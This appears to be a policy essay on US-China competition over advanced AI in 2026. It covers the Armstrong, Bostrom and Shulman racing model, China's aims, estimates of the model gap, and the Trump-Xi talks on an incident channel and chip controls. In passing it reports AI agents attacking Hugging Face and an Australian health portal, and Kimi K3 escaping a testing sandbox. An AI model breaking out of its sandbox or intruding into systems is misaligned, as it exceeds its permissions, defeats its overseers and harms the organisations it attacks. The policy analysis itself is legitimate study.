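
Tegmark expects Washington and Beijing to give up AGI separately, because neither wants a company in its own country to build something that could overthrow it. He told a reader that it is a mistake to think either would do so only because of an agreement with the other. In his view, talks would come later, when regulators wanted to compare methods and the two governments wanted other countries to adopt similar rules.

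This would mean that American restraint is not a concession, but the argument works only if both governments are convinced that AGI is uncontrollable. If American officials thought they had a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, they might approve it despite the risk. AI regulators would also face a pressure that aircraft regulators don't, because a country that certifies a new airliner a year late doesn't risk military defeat. According to one reader of the essay, the underlying disagreement is over whether loss of control is a more serious danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than an uncontrolled machine can accept Tegmark's description of the danger and still want to race.

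### Why can information make a race more dangerous?

Most of these advocates want the two countries to know more about each other. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and found that knowing more about each other can make the race more dangerous.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while its rival has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins because it takes fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the chance of disaster in this example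 is 70 per cent.

A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it does win. When enmity is high, the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk, so teams cut safety. Their rivals do the same, until no team can gain by changing its safety level alone.

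The result depends on what the teams know about capability. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 1, enmity 1 | Capability from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | Capability from 0 to 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every case compared, teams are safest when they don't know whether they are ahead or behind. They then choose a middling level of safety, or complete safety if the race is mild enough. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness.

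When both teams have full information, the danger comes from close races, because the leader knows it has little room for caution. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead, so the chance of disaster rises from 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 to 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2.

### What does that mean for transparency?

This finding is a serious warning about one kind of transparency, which is telling a rival how far one's AI has advanced. If American officials told Beijing that an unreleased model was about to automate AI research, Chinese laboratories might conclude that they had to take more risks. If Chinese officials revealed that they were only two months behind, American companies might reach the same conclusion.

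However, the teams in the model learn only about capability. Talks could also tell each government how careful the other is. Unless enmity is total, a team loses less when a careful rival wins than when a careless one does, because the careful rival is less likely to cause a disaster. A government that learned its rival was testing thoroughly would therefore have less reason to cut corners. This supports Sheehan's case for explaining safety practices. It also gives another reason for Knight and Singer's rule, since methods reveal less about capability than results do.

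The two kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate. Anyone who read a full report on the Hugging Face attack would learn both how OpenAI's safeguards failed and how capable its agents were. On this view, an incident channel would work best if its reports described the failure and included as little as possible about the model.

The United States and China can't be totally ignorant of each other's capabilities, because companies advertise their models' abilities and anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model. The realistic choice is between partial and fuller knowledge, and the model doesn't show in general which is safer. Much depends on whether talks also reduce enmity. When capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, moving from private to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. If talks also cut enmity to 0.5, the chance would instead fall to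 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree to slow down.

In a separate RAND model of the race to AGI, incentives favour acceleration until the players have common knowledge of the global risks and can coordinate on that basis. This suggests that governments should use talks to discuss more about how AI systems have gone wrong and less about how good the next one will be.

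### Two governments are not two teams

The percentages in the table are not forecasts about Washington and Beijing. In the real race, each "team" is a government with several competing companies, and extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the figure in the first column rises from 50 per cent to 80. Slowing China down would not remove the competition among American companies, but a government can impose the same safety rule on all its companies at once, which no team in the model can do.

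The model also assigns each team's capability at random, independently of its rivals'. In reality, Chinese laboratories learn from American models and face limits from American export controls. Also, not every precaution slows a developer down overall. A company that stops its agents from breaking out of tests loses time at first but may later avoid weeks of suspended training.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects everyone equally. A pandemic might, but a failed power grid in one country would not. The model also excludes enmity above 1, the level at which a government would prefer disaster to its rival's victory. Some of the language about the race comes close to expressing that preference, and two governments that held it would have very little to discuss.

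Finally, the teams choose their safety level once, and disaster can happen only after one of them has won. The United States and China, however, can change course after a warning, as OpenAI did when it suspended some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than each would be alone, though two governments would need some way to verify such an agreement.

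## Is China running the same race, and how does it see the talks?

Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that every team wants to build the first powerful AI. American officials usually assume the same about China. In June 2026 Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the contest (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Some researchers instead think that China is competing in AI but not trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, the United States has less to fear from slowing down, and its talk of a race could cause the race it fears.

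### Is the race a fiction?

The concern goes back at least to February 2018, when Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow, and they looked for ways to encourage collaboration by describing the rush to build powerful AI differently. But they acknowledged that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. Beijing's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030.

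By 2025 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had gone further, concluding in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many of the story's promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. *Against racing to AGI* also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way.

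This is more convincing about superintelligence than about AI in general, because Chinese officials do describe AI as a contest. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called it "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers, in Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen also cited Xi's aim of "seizing the initiative" in that competition. An American official could have written the same lines. But Chen was writing about strategic industries and national strength, and described no finish line like Aschenbrenner's threshold, after which one country could disarm all the others.

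*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative of a US-China race takes hold. A Chinese planner who reads the American recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI, or Trump's post that whoever wins AI wins, can reasonably prepare for the worst. But the paper also points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race to superintelligence.

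### Does inventing AI first matter?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first to invent a technology decides much. To draw lessons for AI, he studied the two industrial revolutions and the American rivalry with Japan in computing and electronics. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he found a very different pattern in all three cases from the one the usual theory describes, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries before anyone else.

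In Ding's account, Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms used computers more widely. Ding thinks AI will resemble these general-purpose technologies, which pay off only once many industries have reorganised around them. He expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, according to a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026). To win it, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit AI into factories and hospitals, and a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace them.

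Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, although people often use his theory to suggest that China is winning because its policy emphasises applications. On his theory, China is right to emphasise applications but is behind in spreading them. An essay in China Leadership Monitor likewise finds an "AI implementation gap" in China between new advances and their use across the economy.

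Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his evidence mainly concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways in which AI affects national security. His evidence therefore doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to transform warfare within a few years. If Aschenbrenner is right about the speed, decades of adoption would come too late. If he is wrong, a few months' lead in models matters much less than American officials think, and they could risk some of it in an agreement with China without losing much.

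### What is China trying to build?

Chinese policy is mostly about putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI, mobilise resources nationwide and prioritise applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

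By Chen's count, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. That figure measures how widely AI is used, not how much it raises productivity. Lee notes that local officials have incentives to demonstrate adoption. A factory that installs an AI agent to please those officials may count towards the target as much as one that redesigns its production line.

Leading Chinese companies sound more like American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was its primary aim, and that September he described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but that they believe the takeoff is still a long way off because they have little computing power and are progressing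 more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree (Chan, 2026, *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*).

China is also spending heavily on chips. A state fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third phase in May 2024, and the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI supply chain in January 2025. This is weak evidence of a drive for AGI, because China would need chips even if it only wanted AI in its phones and factories. American export controls also give it a reason to make its own chips, whatever it plans to do with them.

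The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials have found evidence of groups linked to China trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The newspaper infers that China ultimately wants similar capabilities, despite its talk of applications. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show that China wants to reach them first. Training on a rival's answers is a cheap way to stay close behind, but it is a poor way to overtake because the rival has to build the better model before anyone can copy it.

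China's military doctrine is less reassuring. Lee finds little sign in it that the armed forces want restraint, and "intelligentization", their term for building AI into warfare, has been a formal objective since 2019. In October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls that made foreign users fear losing access to its open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off access, but is not doing so.

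The evidence suggests that China wants to stay near the frontier and use AI widely, but doesn't expect a sudden takeoff. It is harder to tell whether China prefers this strategy or lacks the chips for any other, because a government with too little computing power to lead in models has an obvious reason to say that applications matter more.

China's response to the H200 chip is the best available test of whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. By Bessent's account, China ordered few. If Chinese leaders believed that whoever led in AI over the next two years would dominate the world, they would probably have bought every H200 they could get and worried about dependence on American chips later. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, but the small orders are evidence against such a race.

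### How far behind are Chinese models?

Three bodies have published estimates that people use to describe the American lead, and each measures something different.

| Body | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | The best Chinese and American models, on an index that combines many tests | Seven months on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14 (January 2026) |
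| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Open-weight and closed models, whatever their country | Four to eight months, based on outside estimates (December 2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the frontier | About eight months (2026) |

Epoch's figure comes closest to measuring a national lead, because it shows how long a Chinese model took to match a score an American model had already reached. The British figure is only a rough substitute, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. CAISI's figure would be out of date as soon as another Chinese company released a better model than DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three figures predate the models of autumn 2026.

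The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the test. Developers can train on published questions or similar ones, so a model may do better on a public test than on real work. A tester who keeps the questions secret will usually find a wider gap if Chinese developers have done more of this training, and a narrower one if American developers have.

Comparing released models also understates the American lead, because American companies use their newest models internally before they sell them. This matters most for recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

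The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. Suppose the best American models gain 15 points a year on an index and China is six months behind, a gap of 7.5 points. If American progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 15 points. If Amodei is right that progress sped up in the summer of 2026, a six-month lead is now a larger gap in ability than it was a year ago.

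None of these figures can show what China wants, because a company might end up seven months behind either because it was content to follow cheaply or because it was racing with too few chips.

### What do Chinese officials fear from AI?

Official Chinese texts discussed losing control of AI before most American ones did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, oversaw a safety framework in September 2024 that said future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence could come before this. An expert commentary on the regulator's website called this a danger to human survival, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. Around the same time, Michael Kratsios called existential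 risk an "ideological fixation".

In July 2026, Xi combined a warning about AI with a complaint about the United States. In a high-profile speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said AI should always remain under human control. That month he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, The Korea Times reported. Chinese officials use such language to refer to measures like American blacklists and chip controls. Xi also said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

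Lee thinks the people who work on extreme risks in China have far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries. The number of papers on frontier safety published each month rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But the most pressing risk for a Chinese developer is still breaking the rules on political content, which can ruin its business. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who says that AI must be safe may mean that it must not escape, that hackers must not break into it, or that it must not weaken the Communist Party.

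Chen's article of 13 September 2026 shows that the security ministry's first worry is "hostile forces", which could use fake videos and automated accounts to wage public-opinion warfare and divide society. He put this first among six kinds of risk. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also warned about AI-written malware, foreign spies and Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cyber threats. He proposed more Party control, better monitoring, new laws and Chinese-made chips and software, but not slower development.

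The Los Angeles Times summarised the article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Party control, and an American official told the newspaper that it reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. That reading may be too hopeful, because most of the dangers Chen described come from people who use AI against China. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a translated New York Times report, contrasts his concerns with the American fear that AI will escape human control.

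The difference matters for negotiators because a government that fears runaway AI wants American laboratories to be careful, and would learn something useful from a briefing on the Hugging Face attack. One that mainly fears fake videos of its leader would learn little from it, and may see the American negotiators as part of the threat. Cyberattacks are a more promising subject because both governments fear them.

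### Why does Beijing suspect a trap?

Chen included American policy among the dangers of AI. He warned that countries ahead in the technology might invoke national security to impose controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). A year earlier, he had called foreign suppression of China's technology industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025).

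The reaction to Amodei's call for a slower pace was harsher. Two days after the essay appeared, on 14 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" that would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual for containing Chinese AI, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had already made the same charge about safety talks. Only Guo spoke for the government, but the three messages are similar enough to suggest a shared view.

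This suspicion has some basis in what Americans have written. Amodei proposed tighter chip controls along with a slower pace, and both McGuire and Aschenbrenner want Washington to be much further ahead before it offers a serious deal. In August 2025, *Fact Check*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, complained that technological nationalism was "weaponizing AI security" and pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking devices and "kill switches" in AI chips. A month earlier, Trump's action plan had proposed exploring location features for chips.

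Beijing also has less defensive reasons to reject American proposals. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

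In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, so limits on open-weight models would reduce China's influence as well as its sales. In the podcast's account, a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing such models. But China's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened, which would make an incident channel less useful.

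### What would show Beijing's motives?

If Beijing suspects a trap, an offer of risk talks does not clearly benefit it. It would gain some standing by attending, but it would also have to discuss its weaknesses with a government it thinks wants to hold it back.

A government that feels behind may want talks in order to slow the leader, which would fit Kyle Chan's impression that China became readier to talk as it appeared to fall behind. Beijing had an excellent opportunity to do this in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were already asking for a slower pace. It could have praised them and left Trump to explain why he disagreed, but it attacked the proposal instead. According to Lee, Trump said before meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

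This is evidence against the view that Beijing wants talks mainly to slow the United States. Chan's explanation is that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap and don't think a crisis is near. But the evidence is not conclusive. Amodei's plan would have tightened chip controls, so Beijing may have rejected those terms while still hoping for American restraint. Beijing might also prefer American companies to slow down on their own, without asking China to do the same.

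Beijing's behaviour in the talks would help to separate the two motives:

| What to watch | If Beijing mainly fears containment | If Beijing mainly wants to slow the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Its first requests | A promise that safety rules will not justify new controls, and an equal say in standards | Limits on the most advanced training or on automated AI research |
| Its answer to a shared ceiling at the current American level | Suspicion, especially of inspectors | Interest, because China could catch up |
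| Its interest in talks as Chinese models catch up | Little change while the controls remain | Less interest |
| Its view of testing methods that slow nobody down | Acceptable if they reveal little about Chinese models | Of little use |

A Chinese request for chips would not show whether China fears containment or hopes to catch up while the Americans slow down. A government with either motive would want the export controls lifted.

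Neither motive would lead Beijing to accept a mutual pause that kept China in second place. If it did accept one, the most likely reason would be that it had come to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. American officials could look for signs of that fear in how China treats its own companies. China already requires most new public AI models to be registered with the government and to pass tests before release, but these rules generally address political and social risks. In December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a side issue.

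China has had at least one occasion to act on AI safety rather than only talk about it. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese models can also evade the controls around them. If Chinese regulators delayed a leading model because of behaviour like this, China would lose ground to the United States for the sake of safety. Beijing would have little reason to do that just to impress American negotiators.

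## What did the talks of 2026 give and cost the United States?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. The two governments agreed in writing to keep discussing AI risks and to tell each other about serious incidents. The record is short, but so far it does not support some of the fears about talks. China got no better chips in return for the agreement, and there is no sign that American laboratories slowed down at Beijing's request. But the United States has not gained much yet, because the channel for reporting incidents still wasn't working in mid-November.

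### From Beijing to New York

The plan for talks came out of the May summit. Bessent told CNBC that officials would discuss how to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorist groups, according to Semafor. This aim was modest, since a government can pursue it without slowing its own laboratories. It was also awkward to pursue with China, whose leading companies publish open-weight models that anyone, including terrorists, can download.

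Four months passed before the first session, and it is not publicly clear why. Trump's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate with Beijing at all, which may have delayed preparations. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and by mid-September fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Bessent had worried in May about the wrong people getting hold of a model, but by September officials also had to consider models that attacked computers without being told to.

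Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for the first session in New York on 20 September. China Daily's short report on the day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after several on trade. Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

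*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but Biden's team tried to keep that meeting separate from trade. In 2026 the same people negotiated over AI safety and tariffs on the same weekend. Anyone who worries about linking AI safety to trade has reason to dislike this arrangement, whatever the talks produce.

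### What is in writing

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next day he urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September, and Beijing followed on the 26th. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

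The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue, but the published texts do not specify what would trigger a warning or how much each government would tell the other.

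Several specialists gave VOA quite different answers about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country should trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

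The choice of trigger would have affected which incidents were reported in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test, because the agents broke into an American company's systems, but probably not Chan's, because no hospital or power grid failed. Triolo's test would not cover an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health data portal, because it happened in neither the United States nor China, though Beijing would surely want to know about it. A low threshold means frequent reports, each revealing a little about how a company's models behave, while a high threshold might bring no warning through the channel until something had gone badly wrong.

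Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, raised a harder case, in which one country's AI agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message calling it an accident would not be enough, because an attacker would send the same message. To be believed, American officials might have to share records of what the agents had done, and those records could show how the agents work. Triolo similarly says that the channel will last only if the two countries find a way to protect sensitive information.

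The Chinese side seems to want more detail. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been too short in September, and describes three aims for the November session. The first is a shared definition of a major risk, with grades of severity. The second is rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report. The third is to place AI in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

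These aims do not include chips. That is modest evidence against the fear that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get them, though a media account close to the state might not reveal China's bargaining position. The request for consequences is more demanding than anything Washington has described in public. Yuyuan Tantian had earlier warned that safety talks might be a way to contain China, but after the September summit it considered cooperation more likely than it had been a few months before.

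### What happened in Shenzhen?

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump sounded much less interested in managing risk. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other leaders, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

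Trump met Xi the same day for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi told him that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The White House had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

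Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details of what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

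Trump can oppose "globalist regulation" and still accept guardrails with China if by that he means rules made by international bodies, which his administration has rejected all along. But in Shenzhen he also opposed "anything to control" AI, and any useful guardrail would control it to some degree. Either he overstated his position to the other APEC leaders or the guardrails will be very light. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

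The evidence for the understanding on military AI is an interview that Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is stricter. A warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break it, but probably not the second. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, so the leaders' agreement may cover only those.

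Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every target on an AI system's list within seconds is involved in the decision but may not exercise any judgement. So a written version would need to cover how much time and information the human has.

UDN reported that the next formal session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place, so the only confirmed session as of the end of November is the New York meeting on 20 September.

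| Result | Who announced it | In writing? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments | Yes | One confirmed session |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Yes | No published definition of an incident; not working in mid-November |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent, as something he expected | No joint text | Not known to have begun |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | No | Two versions of its scope, no means of checking |
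| Joint guardrails | Trump | No | No details |

The talks' results became broader but less firm between September and November. Both governments have published matching wording on only two of the results, and those two require the least of the governments.

### Can the leader afford to talk?

Bessent defends the talks by pointing to the American lead. In May he called the United States and China the "AI superpowers" but described America as "the undisputed leader in the world", and he doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more room to approve discussions.

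Bessent treats the American lead as a reason to hold talks, while opponents treat it as a reason to refuse them. The two views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of talks. The United States would lose its lead under a shared ceiling on AI, but it can safely describe a testing method to a country that is months behind. Bessent's argument therefore justifies everything he has agreed to so far, but it would be a poor argument for a ceiling.

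The argument for talking because the United States leads has another weakness. If a Chinese company released the world's best model, a government that relied on this argument would lose its reason to talk. That would be a bad time to stop, since both countries would be under great pressure to cut corners.

On 20 November Bessent said "We must stay ahead" because American laboratories provide the best defence against dangerous foreign models, most of which he described as Chinese. He also claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and another OpenAI agent broke into the Australian portal.

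Because of this mistake, Bessent's version understates how much the incident channel would have embarrassed the United States and how much information American officials would have had to share. On the public record of 2026, they would have had at least as much to report as Chinese officials. If AI attacks had come only from Chinese models, Beijing would have done nearly all the reporting and Washington would mostly have listened.

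Senators disagreed about the talks in May, but not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, told Semafor that he supported the administration and hoped for "some kind of international agreement", which was more than the administration was asking for. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department official, was open to the idea but wanted to know the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

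Blumenthal's worry would be a strong objection to joint research but is a weaker one to meetings between officials, because the most valuable secrets are on the companies' computers, and Chinese hackers can target those whether or not Bessent meets He Lifeng.

### Did Beijing get better chips?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them over the internet from data centres in places such as Singapore. The new rule limits this. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

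Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's calculating power. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips. Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, because the department will presume they know about a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to identify its customers.

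The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, the limit on remote computing does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media platforms.

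The rule on remote access could hurt Chinese laboratories considerably. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access might supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. After the trip, Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

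The talks did not lead the United States to ease chip restrictions in 2026. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the new rule, according to the Commerce Department. Bessent was therefore preparing for talks with Beijing while his own department worked on new restrictions against it. The R Street Institute had feared that a finance official might concede too much for the sake of a summit, but there is no sign of that here.

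The case is still an imperfect test, because a scandal also contributed to the rule. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting an affair with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had not done so.

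Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. On 12 November John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and two other committee chairmen asked for four measures on chips and remote access to go into the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Any administration would have found it hard to relax the controls that week, but this one might do so if Beijing asked in a quieter month, with a trade deal at stake.

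Trump's position is not fixed. On 20 November he said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. But he also repeated the usual argument for selling, that China will otherwise make its own.

### What else did Washington give up?

The talks did not visibly slow American development. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies' own decisions, and Trump came home from Shenzhen calling for more data centres.

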